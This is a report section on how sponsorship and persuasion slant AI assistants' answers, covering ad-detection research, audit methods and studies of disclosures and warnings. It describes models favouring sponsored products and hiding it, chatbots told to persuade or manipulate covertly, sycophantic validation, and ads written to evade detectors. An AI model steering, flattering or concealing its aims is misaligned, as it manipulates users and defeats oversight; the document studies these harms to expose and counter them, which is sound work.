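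A user's stated wealth can greatly affect what a model recommends. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and to 88–93% of those with $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, so the model seems to have responded far more to the user's wealth than to the operator's commission. If the student mentioned a generous budget in only one of her two chats, she could easily mistake the effect of the budget for the effect of the name.

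Swapping product names works badly for well-known products, because the model may detect that the specifications are wrong. A brand name can also carry relevant information, such as a reputation for breaking down. Answers vary from run to run, so a single pair of chats can mislead the user in either direction.

Asking a second assistant from another company takes more effort but can expose instructions that only the first operator gave. If the two assistants disagree, she can compare their reasons. Agreement is less useful, since both models may have learned from the same reviews and may search the same web pages.

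A shop's website can also bias a second assistant that has no sponsor of its own. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that shop on a user's behalf in a simulated store. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, bought the best product for the user's requirements in every trial without sponsored placement, but in only 63.3% of trials with it. In a related test, the agent bought an inferior product in none of 60 trials when the product had an ordinary position, and in 48 of 60 when it had a sponsored one. GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly recent, so the problem is not limited to the older models in the flight experiments.

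### Software that looks for ads

Few people will check every answer this way, though software might do it for them. Website ad blockers can recognise an ad by its web address or code, but an ad inside an answer is only text, so a detector has to work from the wording.

Most of the research uses data from Webis, a group of German universities. For the 2024 version of the dataset, researchers collected answers from Microsoft Copilot and another AI search engine, YouChat, and had GPT-4 insert ads into some of them. *TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple detector that was about 98% accurate on answers outside its training data. The same detector failed on ads that blended more naturally into the text, which suggests that it had mostly learned patterns in GPT-4's writing.

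Touché, a research workshop that runs competitions on argument and persuasion, set ad detection as a task in 2025. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 6,748 new answers, of which 2,055 contained ads. The best entry found 75.8% of the ads (its recall), and 78.8% of the answers it flagged contained one (its precision). The runner-up had 98.3% precision but found fewer than half the ads. Another entry had 100% recall and 30.5% precision, the same scores a program would get by flagging every answer, because 30.5% of the answers contained ads.

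Teams also competed to write ads that a detector would miss. The organisers' baseline, which added a sentence recommending the product to the end of a passage, got past the detector 0.4% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the best entry.

In a follow-up, *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors find ads when advertisers change their style. They trained seven detectors on the 2025 Webis data, which has 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with ads. They then rewrote the ads in the test set to be overt or covert, and to appeal to reason or emotion, sometimes using newer models. The table shows the share of ads that four of the detectors found.

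| Detector | Original ads | Overt, emotional ads by newer models | Covert, rational ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (judges each sentence by its words) | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM (judges pairs of sentences) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet (judges pairs of sentences) | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT (judges each word in the context of the whole answer) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

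Most detectors performed worst on covert ads that give reasons, which is the style of the Norvane pitch. The random forest is small enough to run on a phone, but it missed more than half of these ads. ModernBERT's performance hardly dropped. Even on its worst test set, it missed only 22 of 1,904 ads, perhaps because it could connect a flattering adjective with a product name elsewhere in the answer.

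That result is impressive, but it covers only one kind of advertising. In the Webis data, one model wrote an ordinary answer and another then inserted an ad, so every ad is a separate passage in an otherwise unchanged answer. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* builds on this by asking teams to find exactly where an ad is and remove it. In its example, an answer about coffee makers ends with a plug for a tea bottle, and deleting the plug restores the original. Deleting a passage would not repair the Norvane pitch, because the sponsor's goal determined which criteria came first and which laptop went unmentioned. Heineking and colleagues say they have not yet tested detectors on answers written to serve the advertiser from the start.

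### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers contain ads. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the answers with ads, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves alone 95% of the answers without them. Of 10,000 answers, 100 contain ads, and the detector flags 95 of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of alarms that are right is

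95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

About five in six alarms would be false. If half the answers contained ads, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so its usefulness depends heavily on how common ads are where people use it.

The competition results look less impressive after the same adjustment. Ads made up 30% of the Touché test set, which inflates any detector's precision. The winner wrongly flagged about 9% of the answers without ads, so if only 1% of answers contained ads, only about 8% of its alarms would be right. In the 2026 study, ModernBERT wrongly flagged only about 10 of 4,316 answers without ads, so roughly 80% of its alarms would be right at the same 1% rate. A browser extension that warned people about individual answers would need a detector at least that good, or users would soon learn to ignore it.

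### An audit from outside

An auditor can repeat the name swap enough times to separate a preference from chance. Suppose the auditor describes two laptops, a light one with a long battery life and a cheaper one with more storage. The auditor calls the light one "Norvane" and the cheaper one "Calder" in 200 fresh chats, and swaps the names in another 200. The order of the laptops should vary at random, since models may favour whichever comes first.

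In this invented example, the assistant recommends the light laptop in 62% of the chats that call it a Norvane and 41% of those that call it a Calder. The laptop is the same, so the name accounts for the gap of 21 percentage points, give or take chance. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 11 and 31 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

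An auditor needs to compare recommendation rates for the same laptop, not for the same brand. If the assistant always recommends one of the two, it picks the laptop with the Norvane name 62% of the time when that is the light one and 59% when it is the cheap one (100% minus 41%). An auditor who compared those two figures would see a difference of only 3 points and might conclude that the name hardly matters, when the assistant picks the laptop with that name about 60% of the time whichever laptop it is.

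The student in this example can also learn little from a single swap. The Norvane name would win both of her chats about 37% of the time (0.62 × 0.59), but an assistant that ignored names could produce the same result up to 25% of the time. With 20 chats each way, the margin of error would be about 30 points, which is wider than the gap. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 730 chats each way.

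Classifying that many answers usually requires another model, which brings its own errors. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three such judges classified the same replies and produced sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early attempt, the judge also had access to the models' private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". It classified the sponsorship as hidden from users only 3% of the time, whereas the original experiment had found about 96% for the comparable case. An auditor should give the judge only the text that users would see, and check a sample by hand.

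Even a sound audit does not show what caused the gap it finds, which is known as the inference attribution problem. If the auditor can identify the underlying model and run it without the operator's instructions, and the gap disappears, that would suggest that something the operator added caused it. Camargo mentions this kind of reference run, privileged access, and cryptographic proof of which system produced an answer as ways to overcome the problem.

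The system prompt would show whether an instruction exists, and whether it applies only to some customers or some weeks of the year. Camargo describes how a company could steer people more strongly if it expects them to be receptive, in which case test accounts with no history might see nothing unusual. The system prompt would not reveal adjusted scores, so an auditor would also need records of the settings in use. Logs of real conversations would show how many people had asked about laptops, what they had told the assistant first, and which products it never mentioned to them, including any the auditor had not thought to include in a name swap.

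### Keeping advertising out of the answer

These checks miss a lot, so there is a good case for designing assistants that need fewer of them. In one such design, a system that does not know who the advertisers are writes the recommendation, and ads appear in a separate space. OpenAI says ChatGPT's standard ads work roughly this way.

Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence becomes harder to locate, disclose and audit once it enters the writing of an answer. As of May 2026, they had found no company that publicly described selling places inside generated text, but researchers have already designed ways to do it. According to Heineking and colleagues, advertisers bid for a passage in some of these designs, while in others they bid to change the probabilities of the words, so the whole answer may lean towards whoever paid. One such proposal limits how far the answer can move from what the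 model would otherwise have written, but a reader could not see that limit.

Separation also avoids relying on a model to ignore a sponsor, because a model that is never told who paid cannot favour them for paying. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but few stopped recommending the more expensive flight entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often with the instruction than without it, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator can demonstrate the separation to an auditor by running the same questions with the ads on and off, since the answers should differ no more than they do between ordinary runs.

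The main argument against separation is commercial. In the bookshop, a sponsored book did far better when the assistant argued for it than when it merely came first, so an operator that keeps ads out of the answer probably earns less. Users may also lose a little if they ignore the box containing a sponsored product that would have suited them.

Separation also deals only with paid placement, one of several sources of slant. A shop's assistant is a hard case because the operator is the seller. The shop could have one system rank its laptops by the customer's needs and put its promotions in a labelled box beside the result. If the shop instead has the assistant argue for the Norvane, there is no separate ad to label, and the student depends on the shop to tell her what the assistant is meant to do.

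## Saying "this is AI" and saying what the AI is trying to do

A shop whose assistant argues for the Norvane could tell the student that she is chatting with an AI (an identity disclosure) or that the AI is trying to sell her a Norvane (an intent disclosure). Lawmakers have mostly asked for identity disclosures, which EU law has required for chatbots since August 2026.

Researchers have compared these two disclosures mainly by measuring how far a conversation moves people's political opinions. Telling people that a text or chatbot is AI has usually made little difference to how much it persuades them. In the best test so far, telling them what the chatbot was trying to do cut its influence by about half. It is less clear which part of that notice worked, or whether it would work on other subjects.

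### Labels on AI-written messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

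The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it. But people who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. At the low end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the effect (1.73 / 9.74). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

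The label failed even though most readers had not already guessed that an AI wrote the message. Without a label, 31% thought the author was an AI, 39% thought it was a human, and the rest were unsure. Most readers therefore learned something from the label and believed it, but were no less persuaded.

A likely reason is that the case for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever makes it. But a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded that event. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the images' claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

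The word "expert" on the label may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer label might reduce persuasion more. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would have a persuasive effect that the label could reduce. Older participants were a partial exception to the main result, as they responded less favorably to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human.

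### When people take the chatbot for a person

A conversation could be different, since people may react differently to a partner than to an author. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the "AI" and "expert" labels.

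Not everyone believed the description, though. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote comments that clearly treated the partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but the comparison is still weaker than it would be if nearly everyone had believed what they were told.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and found a clear difference. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human one. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers suggest that people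 care more about who is talking when the subject is their health, and that they may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. If doubters are harder to persuade, removing them from only one group makes the human label look more effective than it was. In the extreme case where none of the 87 would have changed their minds, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 1.4. The human label may well have helped, but probably by less than 5.9 points.

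If the effect is real, telling people that a chatbot is AI matters most when they would otherwise mistake it for a person, such as when a company gives its support chatbot a human name and photograph. A student who opens an app called an AI assistant already knows that it is AI.

### One chatbot, three notices

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure directly. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers framed the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They took most of the design from Hackenburg and colleagues, including the prompt that tells the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it is trying to persuade.

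The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was the same for everyone. Its server received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments to the notice.

One group saw no notice. Before the chat, a second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner above and below the chat window repeated this information throughout the conversation.

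The third group saw the same card with three additions. In a highlighted box, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had also been told not to reveal this. Below the box, they quoted the instructions. In a final note, they said the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. For this group, the banner during the chat also mentioned the instruction to change their opinion.

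| | No notice | AI label | AI label plus aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had practically no effect. The first two groups differed by 0.06 points after the researchers adjusted for people's starting opinions. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

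The fuller notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, which is about half of the 13.1-point shift. The 95% interval runs from 4.4 to 9.3 points, so the true reduction could plausibly range from about a third to about 70%.

The second row of the table shows why the AI label had no effect here. Almost everyone recognised a chatbot without help, probably from its polished, fact-heavy style, so the label added nothing to what they knew. In the group that saw no notice, 29.5% even wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. People did notice the real label, as 97.8% of those shown it recalled it at the end.

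The longer card was harder to remember. Of the people who saw it, 79.1% recalled the part about the chatbot's aim, compared with 1.4% of the label-only group, who had seen no such thing. This allows an estimate of how well the disclosure worked on the people who took it in. The plain difference in persuasion between the two groups was 6.66 points, and the difference in recall was 77.7 percentage points. If the disclosure affected only people who could recall it, its effect on them was

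6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points.

That assumption may be wrong. Someone who had forgotten the card by the end of the survey could still have been on guard during the chat, in which case 8.6 is too high.

### How people resisted

People who were told the chatbot's aim scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than people who saw only the label. Participants reported, for example, whether they had been aware during the chat that their partner was trying to persuade them. Even without a notice, the average was around 4.6, above the middle of the scale, so many participants had already sensed the chatbot's purpose.

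They also argued back more, with scores for counterarguing (looking for flaws and thinking of contrary information) rising by 0.49 points. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0), so they had not simply disengaged. Anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7 in every group, and the small rise after the fuller notice was not statistically significant. These participants seem to have resisted persuasion mostly because they thought harder about what they read, rather than because they resented the pressure.

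The persuasion knowledge model predicts this. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after people had given their final opinion, so someone who had just reported no change of mind might say she had argued back even if she hadn't.

When the campaign disclosed its aim, participants rated its methods as less acceptable, supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them, and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. The AI label had none of these effects. Campaigns therefore have little reason to disclose their aims voluntarily, which is an argument for making this disclosure compulsory.

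Whether the disclosure left participants better off is less clear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a model check the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. So the disclosure led people to discount statements that were mostly true. They may have been right to do so, because the chatbot had picked those facts to support one side. But a smaller shift in opinion is an improvement only if the larger one went further than the full evidence would justify, and the experiment measured only the size of the shifts.

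### Which part of the notice worked

The third group learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide the aim, all at once. Any of these could have produced the effect, but the instructions are a likely cause, because people have good reason to be wary when they learn that somebody meant to hide something from them. The instructions also make the card an odd model for real disclosures. A campaign that announced its aim openly would not tell its chatbot to hide it, so an honest notice would lack what may be the card's most alarming line. Such a notice might reduce persuasion less and lose the campaign less goodwill.

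Some evidence suggests that people resist AI persuasion even when the warning they read does not mention concealment. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side their chatbot would take.

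Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5. If these results carry over to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, much of its effect may have come from alerting people to persuasion in general and less from the details of the chatbot's instructions.

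The intervals around 3.2 and 3.5 are each more than 6 points wide, so naming the chatbot's side could still make a difference of a few points. Also, everyone who learned the chatbot's side had read the general warning, so it is unknown how well disclosing the aim works without the warning.

In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning removed a large share of the change in opinion, but that share was only 1.8 points. The chatbots also argued mostly against participants' initial views, and people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. A warning wouldn't prevent that shift, so if it accounts for some of the measured change, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

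Even if a general warning works as well as a specific one, a designer has a reason to prefer the specific one. A general warning applies equally to every assistant, so a student who believes it will also discount the honest comparison of the two laptops. A shop can show a specific warning, such as "this assistant has instructions to sell you a Norvane", only where it is true. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's overall trust in generative AI, but they did not test whether the warning made people less willing to accept a fair answer.

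### Other reasons for caution

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 issues because earlier chatbots had been persuasive on them. The estimated effect of disclosing intent was negative on every issue and similar in the more and less persuadable halves of the set (7.6 and 6.2 points), so the choice of issues probably does not explain the result. Still, the figures describe topics on which people are fairly easy to persuade. The experiment also used one model with one style of persuasion, and disclosure might have had a different effect on a chatbot that relied on stories or friendliness.

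Each participant saw the card once, before a single conversation. Someone who saw the same card every day might stop reading it. Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of chat, whereas a real voter could close the window as soon as she saw the card. For people who would do that, the card would be more effective than the experiment suggests.

The effect may also partly reflect what people were willing to report. Someone who has just read that a chatbot was instructed to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. A follow-up survey some weeks later, presented as unrelated, would help show whether people's opinions changed less or people were just less willing to report the change.

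Finally, a disclosure that halves the shift in opinion might have a larger or smaller effect on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition.

### Where people changed their minds anyway

Knowing the AI's aim made little difference in an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue against a theory that each participant believed, and told 132 of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell about as much as that of the 333 people who had the standard conversation. Of the variations tested, only having the AI persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect.

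The researchers planned for groups large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but ended up with slightly fewer people. They would therefore probably have detected a reduction as large as the one in the UK experiment, but could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

The two results may differ because participants responded reasonably to different situations. Most policies have decent arguments on both sides, so a person who learns that her partner was instructed to support one side can infer that she is missing the other, and has good reason to be cautious. A conspiracy theory often rests on specific factual claims, and if the AI shows that one of them is false, it is false whatever the AI's motive. In the conspiracy conversations, the AI's aim was also easier to see, because it disputed something the participant had just said she believed. But the wording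 of the disclosure could also be responsible, since Costello and colleagues stated the aim more plainly than the UK card did and didn't mention concealment.

Warnings also failed in another study, perhaps for a different reason. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The writers' attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice the slant. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

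Someone who knows a chatbot's aim in a debate can look for flaws in its messages. A writer whose AI assistant suggests half a sentence at a time has no argument to rebut, and some of the slanted views end up in her own prose. If that is the explanation, disclosing the AI's intent will work best when the AI advocates through arguments. It would do less for a student when a shopping assistant completes her search for "laptop with" by suggesting "long battery life".

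### Accusing a chatbot of bias

People can also become more resistant to a chatbot's persuasion after reading something that does not describe its aim. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, then tried to correct the belief over three rounds.

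Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen. A second read a general caution that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Democrats read about a right-wing lean and Republicans about a left-wing one. A fourth saw a stronger version that detailed the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

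| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| General caution | about 1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
| Lean towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The chatbot still corrected people in every group, but less so when they thought it favoured their opponents. Among people who began with a strong belief in the misconception, 34.4% of those shown the blank screen abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those shown the strongest warning. People who saw that warning wrote and argued more. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general, and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

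DiGiuseppe and Robison estimated that the general caution had an effect of only a few hundredths of a point, which is surprising because Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. But the caution described leftover errors that developers are trying to remove, while the warning described a model that somebody may have told to persuade the reader. People may ignore a reminder that AI is imperfect, which they have read many times, and pay attention when they learn that someone could have a motive. The subjects differed too, so this is a guess.

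No participant read a true account of what the chatbot was trying to do. The researchers had instructed it to persuade each person to adopt the consensus view among economists, using the most effective arguments, tone and style without making anything up. A disclosure of that intent would have been identical for Democrats and Republicans, but instead each side read that the same model leaned towards the other. The researchers used only authentic photographs and factual details about Altman, but they selected the facts to fit the reader, so the warnings were themselves advocacy.

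With a real intent disclosure, a reader knows, for example, that the chatbot has instructions to argue against rent control, and she can ask what the policy's defenders say and what evidence they have. If she is told instead that the chatbot belongs to the other side, she mainly learns to distrust it, even when it is right. By economists' standards, the warnings left people with more mistaken beliefs than they would have had without them.

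Both kinds of notice nevertheless had much the same effect in the experiments, where people argued more and changed their views less. A drop in persuasion therefore does not show that a notice has informed anyone. Calder's maker could probably make the shop's assistant less persuasive by telling the student that the company behind it looks down on people like her, even if the assistant had given her the fair comparison.

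### Who writes the disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions accurately because they had chosen them. A real operator would describe its own assistant, and might prefer to say that it "answers your questions about our policy" or "helps you find the right laptop". Both descriptions could be true of an assistant instructed to persuade. A user who trusts such a notice might be less careful than one who saw no notice.

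Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An identity disclosure is much easier to check, since an outsider can usually find out whether a company's chat service is automated. To check an intent disclosure, an auditor would need the operator to hand over the system prompt for comparison.

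## Warnings and training that point out persuasive tactics

An operator that writes its own notice can leave out anything that would make users wary. The student could instead rely on software that names each persuasive technique as the assistant uses it, or get training before she starts. Such help has made people harder to persuade in some experiments, but in others it has mainly lowered their opinion of the AI.

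### Flagging tactics during the chat

The largest effect so far comes from an interface called DISARM. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had instructions to steer each person towards something harmful without revealing its agenda. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might hear arguments for risky investments. The chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The study gave 238 participants DISARM and the other 250 an ordinary chat window.

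After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed users a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). A short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a persuasive tactic. When users clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary in the corner of the window kept count of the tactics.

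An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and preferred the tags. One of them had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

The eight topics were overwork, the drive to optimise and achieve, paid meeting services, trusting companies with data, values across cultures, and the use of AI for mental health support, decisions and personal communication. Participants rated a statement about each topic from 0 to 100. They then chose one topic from two to four whose statements they had rated low, sent the chatbot seven to ten messages, and rated the statement again.

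People without the DISARM interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less willing to act on its advice (3.2, compared with 4.2).

Such a chatbot would probably move people less than 15.3 points on an ordinary topic, because Smith and colleagues chose statements whose ratings had shifted most in earlier research. Some of the movement may also be drift between the first and second ratings, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, though drift would not explain the gap between the groups. Part of that gap might exist because participants were reluctant to admit that a chatbot they knew to be manipulative had persuaded them.

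The experiment cannot show which part of DISARM worked, because everyone in the DISARM group got the notice, tags, explanations and summary together. In Orchinik and Rand's study, a single warning before a chat removed about half of the persuasion, so DISARM's opening notice may account for much of its effect.

### If the flags are wrong

In DISARM, the chatbot made a plan before each reply, committing to at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface took its tags from that plan. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to measure the effect of the tags without a detector's mistakes affecting the results. Software that monitored a shop's assistant would have no such plan and would have to infer the tactics from the text.

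Smith and colleagues tried to detect persuasive tactics in replies but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with their labels was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11). The disagreement between the two people is perhaps the bigger problem, because training or grading a detector requires some agreement on what counts as a tactic. It also leaves some doubt about whether the tags in the experiment were accurate, since a plan to flatter someone does not guarantee a flattering reply. None of the 12 people in the early interviews rejected a tag outright, but that is weak evidence of accuracy.

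Nor did the experiment include an honest chatbot, so there is no estimate of how often DISARM would flag honest answers or what a false flag would do to the user. Even a fairly good detector could cause trouble here. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and its errors are independent of one another. In a conversation with eight replies, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

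The student would see an honest assistant accused of manipulation in more than half of her chats. Because DISARM lowered trust so much, she would probably discount some good advice. When a tactic goes untagged, she may trust the reply too much, assuming it has passed a check. Smith and colleagues also worry that warnings could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they ought to leave.

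This kind of interface also has nothing to highlight when a message persuades by leaving something out, as the pitch for the Norvane partly does.

The flags did not lead most users to question the chatbot closely. In the DISARM group, 28% of messages disputed the substance of the advice, only 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, and 41% showed no resistance. The 41% probably overstates how passive people were after seeing a flag, because it includes messages sent before the first one appeared, roughly three of each person's eight. People who resisted less tended to shift more, but this may be because people who are easy to persuade have less to object to.

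### Warning people about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, published in June 2026, reported a less encouraging result. Each of the 2,610 participants described a dispute from their own life, such as one that began when they excluded somebody. They then exchanged eight messages with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in a control group.

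The table shows how each banner changed people's ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Chatbot seems objective | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human." | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
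| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two detailed warnings also reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again. None of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant.

The contrast between perceptions and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The detailed warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right almost as much as they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. For the strongest warning, the interval for the change in people's belief that they were in the right runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that mattered, so the warning may have had a useful effect that they failed to detect.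 There is firmer evidence that the strongest warning had no useful effect on willingness to repair the relationship, which it raised by 0.09 at most. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what share of the flattery's influence any warning removed.

The researchers offer three explanations, none of which they tested. First, warnings may affect people's considered judgment of an AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood. This fits the finding that no banner changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt. Second, people may assume general warnings apply to others, since most people think others are easier to fool. Third, a warning may lead users to falsely believe they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. The paper also cites Marvel and Ju (2026), whose warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that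 a flattering AI produced in political discussions.

A simpler possibility is that the warning does not help people decide whether they were wrong. For example, a man who left a friend out of a trip might learn from the warning that the chatbot would have taken his side even if he had been wrong. He should then ignore its approval, but he still has only his own version of the dispute, in which he probably had reasons for leaving his friend out.

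### Warning writers about slanted suggestions

Warnings have also failed when the AI helps people write. In an earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested sentences favouring one side. In a later survey, 45% of people who had the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Overall, opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

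Few people in the study by Jakesch and colleagues noticed the assistant's slant. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those whose views it supported and 30% of those whose views it opposed. The study did not test the effect of warning people.

Several of the same researchers later did so in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues mentioned earlier. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted none of the suggested text. Another group read the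 AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information cannot fully explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation immediately afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American. But Dolan gives no separate figures for the people who received these messages, so it is unclear how small a reduction the experiment could have detected.

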